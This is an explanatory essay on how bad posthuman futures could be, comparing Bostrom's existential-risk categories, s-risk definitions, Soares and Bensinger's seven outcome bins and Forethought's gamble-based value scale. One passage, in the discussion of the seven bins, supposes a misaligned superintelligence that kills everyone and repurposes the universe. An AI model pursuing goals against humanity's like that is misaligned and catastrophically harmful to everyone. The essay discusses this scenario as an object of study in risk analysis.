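# Lower bounds on bad futures: why some posthuman outcomes are judged worse than dystopia

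## What it means for a future to be worse than dystopia

Some philosophers and other researchers who study humanity's long-term prospects hold that the worst possible outcomes are far worse than human extinction or the dystopias of fiction. Two imagined futures illustrate this. In one, a tyranny takes permanent control of Earth, and 8 billion people at a time live in misery under it for a million years. In the other, a civilisation with much better technology runs 8 trillion suffering minds on its computers for ten million years. The tyranny produces 8 × 10¹⁵ years of misery and the civilisation 8 × 10¹⁹, which is ten thousand times as much, even if a year is no worse for any of those minds than for a subject of the tyranny. The figures are only illustrative, but most of the subject concerns whether such comparisons make sense and whether anything like the larger number could come about.

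The larger number belongs to a posthuman future, one shaped by beings or machines with capacities far beyond those of present humans. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) used "posthuman" for a society of technologically enhanced beings, much cleverer and longer-lived than people are now, that humans might one day become. The inhabitants who suffer in this future are digital minds, which run on computers and may be able to have experiences. A digital mind could be a copied human brain, a simulated creature or an AI system. Bostrom described the copied brain, or upload, as a mind moved from its biological brain to a computer that emulates the same processes, with memories, skills, values and consciousness intact if the transfer succeeds. In *S-risks*, an introductory talk, Max Daniel (2017) acknowledged that there is no universal agreement on whether a computer could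 host consciousness, but held that most current views in the philosophy of mind allow for artificial sentience in principle.

Any ranking also needs a zero point, which is usually extinction, a future with no minds in it. Bostrom remarked that counting extinction as a disaster assumes that being alive is not worse, which Schopenhauer, for one, denied.

A human-scale dystopia may already have negative value, which would make it worse than extinction. In a BBC Future article that Annabaa (2020) reposted, the journalist Di Minardi pointed out that a future with negative value is worse than one with no value. Minardi cited a 2017 report in which the Global Priorities Project judged that a long future under a particularly brutal world state "could arguably be worse than complete extinction". So "worse than dystopia" is a stronger claim than "worse than extinction". It means that some futures are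 much worse than a tyranny over a few billion people could be.

### Existential risk and lost potential

The standard vocabulary for very bad futures does not mark that distance. Bostrom defined an existential risk as the risk of an outcome that would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or would “permanently and drastically curtail its potential”. The definition comes from his classification of disasters by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). Terminal disasters include some that people survive, such as a life sentence or permanent enslavement, because these take away the life a person aspires to. Existential risks are both global and terminal, so whether a global tyranny counts depends on whether it is permanent. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as endurable, since humanity could recover from it. A world government that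 used surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt, and so halted progress for good, would be an existential disaster. Bostrom modelled that case on Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.

In a later paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes by their relation to technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation has close to the greatest productive power and control over nature that it could ever achieve. There are four classes:

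- Human extinction, before maturity. A terrorist releases an engineered virus that kills everyone.
- Permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilisation collapses after the easily mined coal, oil and ores have run out, and nobody can rebuild it.
- Flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches maturity in a dismally and irremediably defective way. One upload outstrips everybody else and remakes the world to suit itself.
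- Subsequent ruination, in which a mature civilisation starts with good prospects and then loses them for ever. Hostile aliens with better technology conquer it.

A stagnant humanity could not run trillions of digital minds, so futures like the one in the opening example fall under flawed realisation or subsequent ruination. But those classes also include much milder cases. The selfish upload's world might be pleasant and narrow, contain nothing that feels, or be full of torment. In 2002, Bostrom acknowledged in a parenthesis, without elaborating, that in a worst case it would be “worse than worthless”.

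The definition of existential catastrophe measures how far a future falls short of the best that humanity could achieve. Suppose that best is worth 100. Futures worth 5, 0 and minus 1,000 are then all existential catastrophes, and the definition doesn't distinguish between them. Neither does "maxipok", the rule of thumb that Bostrom drew from it, which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Someone who followed only that rule would have no reason to prefer the future worth 5 to the one worth minus 1,000.

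### Dystopias and disappointing futures

In *The precipice*, a book on existential risk, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) distinguishes three ways humanity can lose its potential: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is “locked into a terrible form, with little or no value”. He classifies such dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them.

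An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants, but it lasts because anyone who departed from it first would be worse off. Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes a hypothetical society with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the arrangement but has good reason to keep it going. An enforced dystopia suits a few people, who impose it on the rest, as the Party does in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In a desired dystopia, most of the inhabitants approve of their society but are mistaken about its value. A civilisation might look prosperous from outside after handing over all its work, and finally its own place, to machines that behave like people but have no experiences.

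The machine world shows how much the label depends on one's moral theory. Anyone who thinks that value requires consciousness would conclude that everything of value has been lost. Someone whose first concern is to prevent suffering may find little to object to, since nothing in that world suffers. Under classical utilitarianism, which adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, even a world where everyone lived for ever at the standard of the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries might count as a dystopia, because it would fall so far short of what technology could make possible.

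Some writers use a separate term, "disappointing future", for outcomes in which humanity avoids extinction, collapse and dystopia but never comes near its potential. In a typical example, about ten billion people live on Earth until the sun expands, richer and somewhat happier than people now, but they never settle another planet. On a view that counts each additional happy life as much as the last, staying on Earth could forfeit a trillion times the value of what exists today. Such a future might technically qualify as an existential catastrophe, but its human inhabitants could all have good lives. If wild animals' lives contain more suffering than happiness, and there are enough of them, total welfare could still be negative. Futures like this can be almost exactly as far from the best as extinction is, without containing anything like the suffering minds of the opening example.

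### S-risk and its two definitions

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor made this complaint in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing the worst futures. They called Bostrom's definition unfortunate because it groups events that lead to vast suffering with events that lead to extinction. They proposed a second category, the suffering risk or s-risk.

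Daniel defined s-risks by extending both axes of Bostrom's grid, intensity and scope. The new level of intensity, above terminal, covers fates that a person might rank below death. Daniel's examples were torture for the rest of one's life with no chance of escape, and the life of a hen in a battery cage. The new level of scope, above global, covers all sentient life in the universe. An s-risk is at the highest level of both. Daniel defined it as the risk of an outcome that would bring severe suffering on a cosmic scale, “vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on ...”.

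The Center later adopted a different test. The version of its article last edited in August 2019 defines an s-risk as a risk of suffering in cosmically significant amounts, where significant means “significant relative to expected future suffering”. Expected suffering is the average across all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities, and the Center counts only suffering that people today can do something about.

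The opening example shows how the change matters. About 117 billion people have ever been born, and at 25 or 30 years of life each, they have lived about 3 trillion years in total. The million-year tyranny, at 8 × 10¹⁵ years, is more than two thousand times that. If only human suffering counts, it easily meets Daniel's requirement on quantity, though a single planet is hardly a cosmic scale. Under the Center's test, whether the same tyranny is an s-risk depends on what else one expects. For a forecaster who thinks digital minds are impossible, the tyranny would bring far more suffering than everything else they expect. A forecaster who gives the civilisation of suffering minds a 1% chance already expects 8 × 10¹⁷ years of misery from it, a hundred times what the tyranny would bring, and may not regard the tyranny as an s-risk.

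That dependence looks odd in a definition. Also, if a disaster is almost certain, the expected total already includes it, so its arrival barely raises that total. The sensible fix is to compare the suffering if the disaster happens with the suffering if it does not.

Researchers at the Center accepted the relative test because the absolute one was too broad. Any civilisation that spreads across a galaxy will contain more total suffering than Earth has seen, simply because of its size. Readers complained that even a galaxy-wide utopia with occasional headaches would count as an s-risk, and so as something to prevent. Daniel's word "severe" rules out headaches, but people often drop it when they repeat the definition. The relative test also reserves the term for outcomes large enough to matter in practice to anyone who prioritises reducing suffering.

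Under either definition, an s-risk need not make the future bad on the whole. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that an event creating 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones would be an s-risk but not an existential risk. Daniel imagines a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Whether either future is good on the whole depends on one's exchange rate, meaning how much happiness it takes to outweigh a given amount of suffering. If the lives are otherwise comparable, the Center's future is good on the whole unless one unhappy life outweighs more than ten billion happy ones, while Daniel's is bad on the whole if one outweighs more than three. A researcher who replied in the forum thread *Question about terminology for lesser x risks and s risks* prefers to reserve "s-risk" for astronomical suffering that makes the value of the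 whole future negative, but admits to having no perfectly clear definition.

None of these usages implies that s-risks are likely. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, the worst of them seem much less likely than human extinction. Daniel argued that being the worst risks does not by itself make preventing them the best thing to do, because that also depends on how probable they are and whether anyone can reduce them.

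### How a posthuman future can exceed a dystopia

A simple dystopia is a lasting bad society on a human scale. A posthuman future can be worse because more minds can suffer, their suffering can be more intense and last longer, escape can be impossible, and the outcome can be irreversible.

The human population grows slowly because a generation takes at least about fifteen years. Bostrom noted that uploads and machine intelligences could reproduce almost instantly if they had the resources, so hardware and energy would determine the size of their population. People go numb or lose consciousness, which limits how intensely they can suffer, but a designed mind might lack that protection. Total suffering could still be vast without extreme agony. Daniel put the severity of s-risks at roughly the level of factory farming and attributed the vast total to their scope.

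A digital mind need not age, so it could suffer for as long as its computer has power. Its operator could also run it so fast that it experiences months while a few seconds pass outside.

A future may be judged worse than dystopia if those who suffer in it cannot escape. Some people manage to flee even the harshest states, and death eventually ends the suffering of the rest. A digital mind has nowhere to flee, and if its operator keeps a copy, the suffering can resume after the running version is deleted.

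Irreversibility concerns the civilisation, and it separates these futures less sharply from a simple dystopia, which is lasting by definition. But permanence is easier to believe in when the ruling power is technologically mature. Dictators die, their successors quarrel, and tyrannies face rivals, while a technologically mature power might have none of these weaknesses. Expansion into space could make matters worse. Bostrom thought that a race to colonise the cosmos might be difficult or impossible to halt once begun.

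Total suffering is the number of sufferers multiplied by the intensity and duration of their suffering, so a thousandfold increase in each makes the total a billion times larger. Inescapability and irreversibility matter mainly because they prolong suffering, although many people would also say that a year without hope is worse than the same year with an end in sight. A future need not exceed a dystopia in every one of these respects to be worse. If it contained a trillion minds in mild discomfort and the dystopia had a few billion in agony, the ranking would depend on whether many small pains can add up to something worse than fewer great ones, and moral theories differ on this.

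### Two meanings of "lower bound"

People who discuss how bad the future could get use "lower bound" for two different claims. Let V(f) be the value of a future f, with extinction at zero.

A "lower bound on bad futures" can mean a limit on how bad any future could be. On this reading, there is some number L such that the value V(f) ≥ L for every possible future f, however many minds suffer and for however long. The phrase can also mean that the worst future is at least as bad as some amount b, because there is a possible future g with V(g) ≤ −b. If a miserable year counts as minus one and years simply add up, the civilisation of suffering minds gives b a value of 8 × 10¹⁹, provided that such a civilisation is possible.

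The claims are compatible, and together they imply that the worst possible future lies somewhere between L and −b. One credible description of a possible future is enough to show that the worst case is at least that bad. But adding more descriptions can't establish a floor, because the next might be worse. That requires a general argument, either about what physics permits or about how value adds up.

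The level of the lower bound L matters as well as its existence. If L is far below the value of the tyranny, a future could be much worse than the tyranny. But if a moral theory sets L so high that a million years of tyranny already comes close to it, then a tyranny with a thousand times as many victims that lasts ten times as long is hardly any worse, and on that theory no future is much worse than dystopia.

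## Scales that rank futures from best to worst

Saying how much worse one future is than another requires a scale. Three existing scales measure different things. Daniel's chart sorts risks by how many beings they would affect and how badly. In 2022, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, sorted whole futures into seven bins. *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses gambles to give each future a number.

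### Scope against severity

Daniel's chart derives from the grid of six boxes that Bostrom drew in 2002. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) contains Bostrom's enlarged version. It adds a level of severity below endurable, for harms that people barely notice, such as the loss of one hair. It also replaces "terminal" with "crushing", which means death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. Above global scope, it adds trans-generational, for harms that affect numerous generations, and pan-generational, for harms that affect all or almost all generations to come. Existential risks are at least crushing and at least pan-generational. Bostrom put one more level in brackets at the far end of each axis, "cosmic" for scope and "hellish" for severity. The note to the chart defines every level except those two, and none of Bostrom's fourteen examples belongs to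 either.

Daniel put s-risks in that empty corner by definition, as risks with the greatest possible scope and severity. Extinction would remove everything valuable, whereas an outcome in the corner would also add things that people want to avoid no matter what. Showing that any particular future would reach that corner requires separate evidence.

The chart ranks risks only partially. If two risks are equally probable, the one higher up and further to the right is more serious. But when one risk is wider in scope and the other more severe, as with a recession across a whole country and a single fatal car crash, the chart doesn't show which is worse. It also has no numerical scale, so it can't show how many extinctions an s-risk is equivalent to.

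Daniel also rejected the argument that preventing s-risks is the best thing to do because they are the worst risks and the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks. The second premise is faulty because "worst" here refers only to scope and severity, while the value of working on a risk also depends on how probable it is, how far work can reduce it, and how much other people are already doing. The premise could also be read as a moral judgment that the worst outcomes deserve special priority whatever else one expects. Daniel set that reading aside, but doubted that a value judgment could support the argument on its own.

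Suppose an s-risk would be a thousand times as bad as extinction. If a year of work lowers the probability of the s-risk by one in ten trillion, and a year of work on extinction risk lowers the probability of extinction by one in a billion, then the work on extinction does ten times as much expected good. Different figures could reverse this result, and the chart doesn't give figures for severity or for changes in probability.

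The two kinds of risk can also need different work. Daniel's toy example is a superintelligent AI that shuts down by default after a thousand years, which would do little to prevent extinction but would prevent very long-lasting suffering. Disaster shelters make extinction less likely but leave the course of the future roughly unchanged if humanity survives anyway. Daniel's case for working on s-risks therefore rested on the further claims that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, that some existing work already reduces them, and that few people were working on them. In 2017, Daniel knew of only one organisation in the effective altruism movement that focused explicitly on s-risks, Daniel's own Foundational Research Institute, since renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk.

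### Seven bins from Strong Utopia to Strong Dystopia

The chart plots a harm without counting any good in the same future. Daniel's universe that is one quarter suffering therefore belongs in the far corner, even for someone who thinks the happiness in the other three quarters outweighs it. Soares and Bensinger instead sort whole futures into bins, weighing the good against the bad.

| Bin | Threshold |
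|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the value the future could have had |
| Weak Utopia | Loses more than 5% of that value, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with computers that run "glorious merely-human civilizations" |
| Pretty Good | Worse than Weak Utopia, but at least as good as filling the same region with lives like that of a typical, fairly happy person in 2022 |
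| Conscious Meh | Worse than Pretty Good but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious Meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe, but short of Strong Dystopia |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible |

The reachable universe is everything humanity could reach before being stopped by cosmic expansion or the defended borders of an advanced alien civilisation. An empty universe is the line between "meh" and dystopia, which matches the usual convention of setting extinction at zero. The two "meh" bins cover the same range of value and differ only in whether anyone is there to experience the future. In a typical Unconscious Meh future, an AI has turned everything into tiny, pointless molecular shapes.

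People can use the bins without first agreeing on a unit of value, because most of the thresholds are concrete comparisons. A reader who asked whose idea of value to apply was told to use their own. But the comparisons are vast in scale. Pretty Good requires fairly happy lives across the whole reachable universe, so if value grows with the number of such lives, a future in which ten billion contented people never leave Earth is only Conscious Meh.

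The bins below zero are much coarser. A single bin, Weak Dystopia, covers nearly all of the enormous gap Soares stressed between a rather dystopian future and the worst possible one. It includes a future with slightly more misery than joy, the million-year tyranny, and the civilisation of 8 trillion suffering minds, although one of the last two contains ten thousand times as much misery as the other.

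Soares also estimated how four scenarios would turn out, but called the numbers off-the-cuff guesses that a few more minutes' thought might change. In one scenario, humanity solves every problem in aiming artificial superintelligence at what people would ideally want. A reader objected that this is a good outcome by definition and that most of the uncertainty lies elsewhere.

In another scenario, humans somehow never build advanced AI or radically raise their own intelligence. Soares thought this unrealistic, and expected that humanity would probably lose control of its future in the end: a 50% chance of losing it to an evolved alien species, 30% to misaligned AI that aliens had built, and 20% of keeping it. Soares's odds convert to these rounded percentages:

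| Outcome without superintelligence | If humans keep control | Over all three possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | 14% | 3% |
| Weak Utopia | 68% | 15% |
| Pretty Good | 3% | 21% |
| Conscious Meh | 7% | 15% |
| Unconscious Meh | 7% | 42% |
| Weak Dystopia | 1% | 3% |
| Strong Dystopia | under 0.5% | under 0.5% |

In the third scenario, a random alien species that has learned to control its own AI takes over the reachable universe tomorrow. Soares's best guess was that this would turn out much better than an empty universe, and that bad cases, such as sentient sadists, would be fairly rare. But humans are both sentient and capable of sadism, and Soares granted that it is hard to be confident from a sample of one. In the fourth scenario, humans build a superintelligence whose goals differ from theirs. Soares expected it to kill everyone and do something boring with the universe,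 and was about 90% confident that if hundreds of superintelligences were produced at random, fewer than 1% would be conscious.

Soares expected misaligned AI to do worse than aliens on average, but thought that the best and worst outcomes that non-humans bring about would probably both come from conscious aliens. Beings that share some human concerns are more likely to affect what humans care about, for better or worse. In all four scenarios, Soares put the chance of Strong Dystopia above zero but below 0.5%, because it would require something actively trying to make the universe as bad as possible by human standards. Whether a 0.5% chance is small enough to ignore depends on how bad Strong Dystopia would be compared with how good the best outcome would be, which the bins don't measure.

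### A scale built from gambles

In a Forethought essay for the series *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill use a scale with two fixed points. Extinction, meaning that the human population falls to zero and leaves no morally valuable successor, has a value of 0. A best feasible future has a value of 1 and is defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, given a well-informed view of the probabilities.

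Another future f has value V(f) = p if having it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future and 1 − p of extinction. A future above 0.5 is "mostly-great", and one above 0.9 is a eutopia. So a future falls short of mostly-great if a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than having that future for certain. Crossing a threshold adds no extra value, so going from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55. Someone can judge that a gamble has better prospects and still refuse it because they think it wrong to run large risks on other people's behalf.

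Forethought's test case is "common-sense utopia", a future in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, with little suffering among animals or digital minds. According to *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), it is common sense to prefer a guarantee of this future to a gamble with a 99.9% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of a better future, however good. That preference puts common-sense utopia above 0.001 on the gamble scale. If value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, its score could be much lower, because it occupies one solar system and the best feasible future would use billions of galaxies.

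The scale extends naturally below zero. For a future worse than extinction, one mixes it with the best feasible future until the gamble is exactly as good as extinction. If p is now the chance of the best feasible future, then

p × 1 + (1 − p) × V(f) = 0, so V(f) = −p / (1 − p).

Suppose that a gamble with a 90% chance of the best feasible future and a 10% chance of f would be exactly as good as extinction. Then V(f) is −0.9 / 0.1, or −9. If the break-even chance of the best future is 50%, V(f) is −1. At 99% it is −99, and at 99.99% it is −9,999. Negative values can be read as limits on acceptable risk. If V(f) is −9, a gamble between f and the best feasible future is worse than extinction when the chance of f is above 10%.

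The Better Futures series contains little about this region. In answers to readers' questions, Moorhouse explained that the authors left out negative futures to keep their argument focused on making good futures better. They did not think such futures should be ignored or were very unlikely in absolute terms.

Forethought illustrates moral uncertainty with three versions of utilitarianism, and the example shows how much negative values can matter. The worst feasible future is at −1 if value has no limit in either direction, −1 if it has both a ceiling and a floor, and −10,000 if it has only a ceiling. Someone who divides their confidence equally among the three and averages the values gets −3,334. They then choose between two options. The safe one offers a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, with the rest split evenly between eutopia and extinction. The ambitious one offers a 70% chance of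 eutopia, 20% of extinction and 10% of dystopia. If eutopia counts as 1 and "dystopia" means the worst feasible future, the safe option scores about 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333. Nearly all of the −333 comes from the worst future's value of −10,000 under the version with only a ceiling.

Forethought considers that way of averaging arbitrary because it assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same under all three theories. Giving each theory's values the same variance instead makes the options look about equally good, with the safe one slightly ahead. Comparing the theories in pairs strongly favours the ambitious one. The numbers are therefore useful within a single moral view, but they don't determine how to weigh one view against another.

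Within one view, assigning numerical values to futures can reveal trade-offs that a list of catastrophes would miss. In an example from *Beyond Existential Risk*, governments can form a strong world government that would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century but make the whole future 5% less valuable. If the future would otherwise be worth 1, refusing has an expected value of 0.99 and accepting has 0.95. Bostrom's maxipok rule still recommends accepting, because it is based only on the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Bostrom argued in defence that the concept of existential catastrophe works best when likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* counters with the example of a permanent dictator, whose society could be anything from maximally good to maximally bad depending on what the dictator wanted.

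On a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1, moving one percentage point of probability from the best feasible future to extinction lowers expected value by 0.01. Moving one percentage point from extinction to a future at −9 lowers it by 0.09, nine times as much, but does not change the probability of existential catastrophe.

### Four futures compared

The table places the same four futures on each scale. In the first, a tyranny rules Earth for a thousand years and then ends, after which civilisation recovers and does about as well as it ever could have. In the second, humanity stagnates on Earth permanently, with lives that are worth living on the whole. In the third, the universe is empty. In the fourth, one galaxy is full of suffering minds and the rest of the reachable universe is empty. The placements on the gamble scale are based on the assumptions that value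 grows in proportion to resources and that the galaxy's suffering is as intense as the best feasible future's happiness.

| Future | Scope and severity | Seven bins | Gamble scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousand-year tyranny that ends | Trans-generational and crushing, so not existential | Strong Utopia | Close to 1 |
| Permanent stagnation on Earth | Pan-generational and crushing, so existential | Conscious Meh | About 10⁻³⁶ |
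| Empty universe | Pan-generational and crushing, so existential | Bottom of Unconscious Meh | 0 |
| Galaxy of suffering minds | Cosmic and hellish | Weak Dystopia | About −5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The figure for stagnation uses two of Bostrom's estimates. If a billion people can live on Earth for another billion years, there will be at least 10¹⁶ human lives. Computers across the accessible universe could support at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. The figure for the galaxy uses Forethought's estimate that humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies.

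All three scales rank the tyranny best and the galaxy worst, but the distances between the futures differ greatly from scale to scale. The tyranny's place near the top may be the most surprising. If it ruled 8 billion people throughout its thousand years, they would live a total of 8 trillion years under it, more than twice as many as all humans have lived so far. But a thousand years is only a millionth of a billion years, so the tyranny barely changes a total taken over the whole future. On the chart it is still a crushing harm to many generations, whatever follows. Bostrom lists an "ephemeral global tyranny" among the harms that fall short of existential risk. If nothing good followed the tyranny, the whole future would be a Weak Dystopia, worse than an empty universe.

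Bostrom's chart puts stagnation and an empty universe in the same category, because he classes every existential catastrophe as pan-generational and crushing. That label fits humanity's prospects better than the lives of people in a stagnant future, who may be doing well. Daniel measured severity by how bad an outcome is for one affected individual, and on that measure a comfortable stagnation is hardly severe. On the gamble scale, the two futures score almost the same if value grows with resources. Moorhouse warned against picturing futures with tiny scores as barren, since the joy in them would be real and could far exceed everything humanity has enjoyed so far. Stagnation might score much higher on a moral view that sets a low upper limit on value. In Forethought's illustration, common-sense utopia gets 0.8 on such views.

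The galaxy's ratings differ most between the scales. It is in the worst corner of the chart, but its score on the gamble scale is so close to zero that a one-in-20-billion chance of the best feasible future would compensate for it. By Bostrom's estimate of what computers could support, this galaxy might contain 5 × 10⁴³ years of suffering, and its score is tiny only because the scale's unit, a universe of flourishing, is so large.

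If the value of good futures has a low ceiling, the scale's unit is small, and bad futures can have very large negative scores. Suppose that common-sense utopia around one star is worth 0.8, that the same amount of torment around one star is worth −0.8, and that torment adds up across stars. Forethought's figures imply about 500 billion stars per galaxy, so the galaxy of suffering minds would score about −400 billion, far below the −10,000 that Forethought used as an illustration. If badness also has a floor at −1, the galaxy would score close to −1.

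The unit also depends on cosmology. As Forethought notes, astronomers began to realise around the 1920s that the affectable universe is more than a billion times larger than people had thought. If value grows with resources, that discovery divided the score of every future of fixed size by more than a billion, although the futures themselves had not changed.

### Moral views that have no place for the numbers

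Forethought's numbers exist only for moral views that meet four conditions from expected utility theory. Completeness requires that the view can compare any two prospects. Transitivity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Independence requires that mixing two prospects with the same third possibility never changes which is better. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

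Forethought accepts that a reasonable view might break these rules. For example, someone may think that a free but poor future is neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as a rich but servile one. Others reject the idea that outcomes can be good or bad from an impartial standpoint, and for them neither the bins nor the numbers make sense. The philosopher Erik Carlson has shown that measurement is still possible on some views that leave some outcomes incomparable. Someone who can't put a number on a galaxy of suffering minds may still judge it worse than an empty universe, which is enough to class it as a dystopia.

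Continuity matters most for the worst futures. A person may believe that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a galaxy of torment is worse than certain extinction, however good the alternative. On that view, no value of p below 1 makes the gamble as good as extinction, and −p / (1 − p) falls without limit as p approaches 1.

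## Whether badness has a floor

Refusing every gamble that risks torment is an extreme position. Most moral views allow happiness to make up for suffering at some rate. On those views, how bad a future can be depends on that rate and on whether its total value keeps falling as suffering grows or eventually levels off.

### Exchange rates

On the simplest view, a future's value is its happiness minus its suffering, with the suffering multiplied by the exchange rate k:

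V = H − kS

H and S stand for total happiness and total suffering, counting intensity, duration and the number of minds. Classical utilitarianism sets k at 1.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a future with 10²⁵ unhappy beings among 10³⁵ happy ones. If each happy life adds one unit of value and each unhappy life subtracts k units, where k is the exchange rate, the future's total value is V = 10³⁵ − k × 10²⁵. At an exchange rate of 1, the unhappy lives reduce the total by one ten-billionth, and at 1,000 they reduce it by one ten-millionth. At ten billion, they cancel out the happy lives exactly. At a trillion, the total is negative and 99 times as large as the value of the happy lives alone.

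One unhappy life can cancel out ten billion happy ones even if a moment of pain counts much less than ten billion times as much as an equally intense moment of pleasure. If each unhappy being suffers a thousand times as intensely as the happy ones enjoy themselves, and lives a thousand times as long, then pain only has to count 10,000 times as much as equally intense pleasure.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, considers how much an otherwise good future could be damaged by executed threats, meaning harms that someone carries out because the threatened party did not give way. Suppose that such harms take up 1% of all resources. If goods and bads weigh equally, even the worst use of that 1% lowers the future's value by only two percentage points, one for the lost good and one for the added bad. *Convergence and Compromise* concludes that if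 bads weigh 100 times as much, the future's value is certainly negative.

If a share s of resources produces bads, the rest produces goods, and each unit producing bads counts k times as much as a unit producing goods, the total value is (1 − s) − ks. This is zero when k = (1 − s) / s.

| Share of resources that produces bads | Exchange rate above which the whole is bad |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 3 |
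| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 99 |
| One in a million | 999,999 |
| One in ten billion | About ten billion |

Exchange rates also affect whether preventing extinction is good. In their article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor compared preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets for possible futures. It is worthwhile by a person's own values only if they expect the ratio of future happiness to future suffering to exceed their exchange rate. Some prominent effective altruists had privately estimated that ratio at a million to one, which would be more than enough for someone with an exchange rate of 1,000. Althaus and Gloor thought that was far too high, because allowing for unknown dangers should move any estimate closer to one to one. They still accepted that the ratio is above one, and plausibly well above, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally.

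But expected happiness can exceed expected suffering even when most futures are bad. If there is a 1% chance of a future worth 1,000 and a 99% chance of one worth −1, expected happiness is about ten times expected suffering. Althaus and Gloor made the same point about the median future, since most of the happiness they expected came from a few unlikely scenarios that contain vast amounts of it.

### Ceilings and floors

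These sums treat value as linear, so twice as much suffering is always twice as bad. Forethought notes that linear views also rank a very small chance of a near-best future above a guarantee of common-sense utopia, which many people find hard to accept.

The expected value of the future may also be undefined. Suppose that each time the possible amount of value doubles, its probability only halves. Then every doubling adds the same amount to the expected value, and the sum grows without end. If the same is true of suffering, the expected value is an infinite gain minus an infinite loss, which has no definite answer. In *The unexpected value of the future*, the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson argues that the evidence about humanity's future plausibly supports a distribution with no defined expected value. Views that add up value and maximise its expectation would then imply that no real-world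 option is ever better than any other.

A moral view can avoid this if it is bounded, meaning that value has a limit. A view is bounded above if goodness has a ceiling and bounded below if badness has a floor. A ceiling alone does not solve the technical problem because it removes the infinite gain but leaves the infinite loss. Every option that risks this loss would then have an expected value of minus infinity.

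The limits make little practical difference if they apply to the whole universe. Forethought points out that the universe is probably large enough to contain a vast number of other civilisations, so anything humanity does changes the total by only a tiny fraction. Any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so even on a view with a floor, twice as much suffering caused by humanity would be about twice as bad.

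A floor therefore limits how bad humanity's future can be only if it applies to the difference humanity makes. Forethought warns that such views have a serious defect. They can rank one option above another even when the second gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of total value.

A simple formula shows the effect of a low limit. Let x be the amount of good in a future, measured in common-sense utopias, and let the future's value be x / (1 + x). One such utopia is worth 0.5, nine are worth 0.9 and 99 are worth 0.99, and no amount reaches 1. Bads follow the same curve downwards, towards a floor at −1.

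Suppose the million-year tyranny contains one unit of bads, which makes it worth −0.5. The civilisation of 8 trillion suffering minds contains 10,000 times as much misery but is worth −0.9999, so it is only about twice as bad. Without a floor, it would be 10,000 times as bad.

### Joint and separate aggregation

Most futures would contain both goods and bads, and a bounded view can combine them in two ways. Suppose v is the function that turns amounts into value, g is the amount of goods and b is the amount of bads. Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods and then applies the limits to the difference, which gives v(g − b). Separate aggregation applies the limits to each and then adds the results, which gives v(g) + v(−b).

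The choice between separate and joint aggregation hardly matters for small amounts but can decide the value of a very large future. Forethought's example is a civilisation that has spread to all 10²² stars of the affectable universe and uses one part in 10²² of its resources for bads. The same fraction of the world's $400 trillion of wealth would be a few millionths of a cent. With the formula above, the goods are worth almost exactly 1, and the bads, which amount to one star system's worth, count for −0.5. Separate aggregation gives the future a score just under 0.5, so it fails to be mostly-great, while joint aggregation gives it almost exactly 1. Under separate aggregation, the score would stay above 0.9 only if the bads amounted to less than a ninth of a star system.

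If the civilisation uses 1% of its stars for bads, 10²⁰ star systems are bad and the rest are good. The results below assume that each bad star system counts for −1 when badness has no floor.

| How the view combines goods and bads | Floor at −1 | Floor at −10 | No floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | About 0 | About −9 | About −10²⁰ |
| Jointly, with equal weights | About 1 | About 1 | About 1 |
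| Jointly, with bads weighing 100 times as much | About −1 | About −10 | About −10²⁰ |

The first row matches the general result in Forethought's essay. If executed threats take up a small but meaningful share of resources, a large future will probably reach both the ceiling on goods and the floor on bads. If the floor is at least as far from zero as the ceiling, the future is worth zero at most. If the floor is much deeper, or there isn't one, the bads outweigh the goods and the future is probably worse than extinction. With joint aggregation, the outlook is much better unless bads weigh very heavily against goods.

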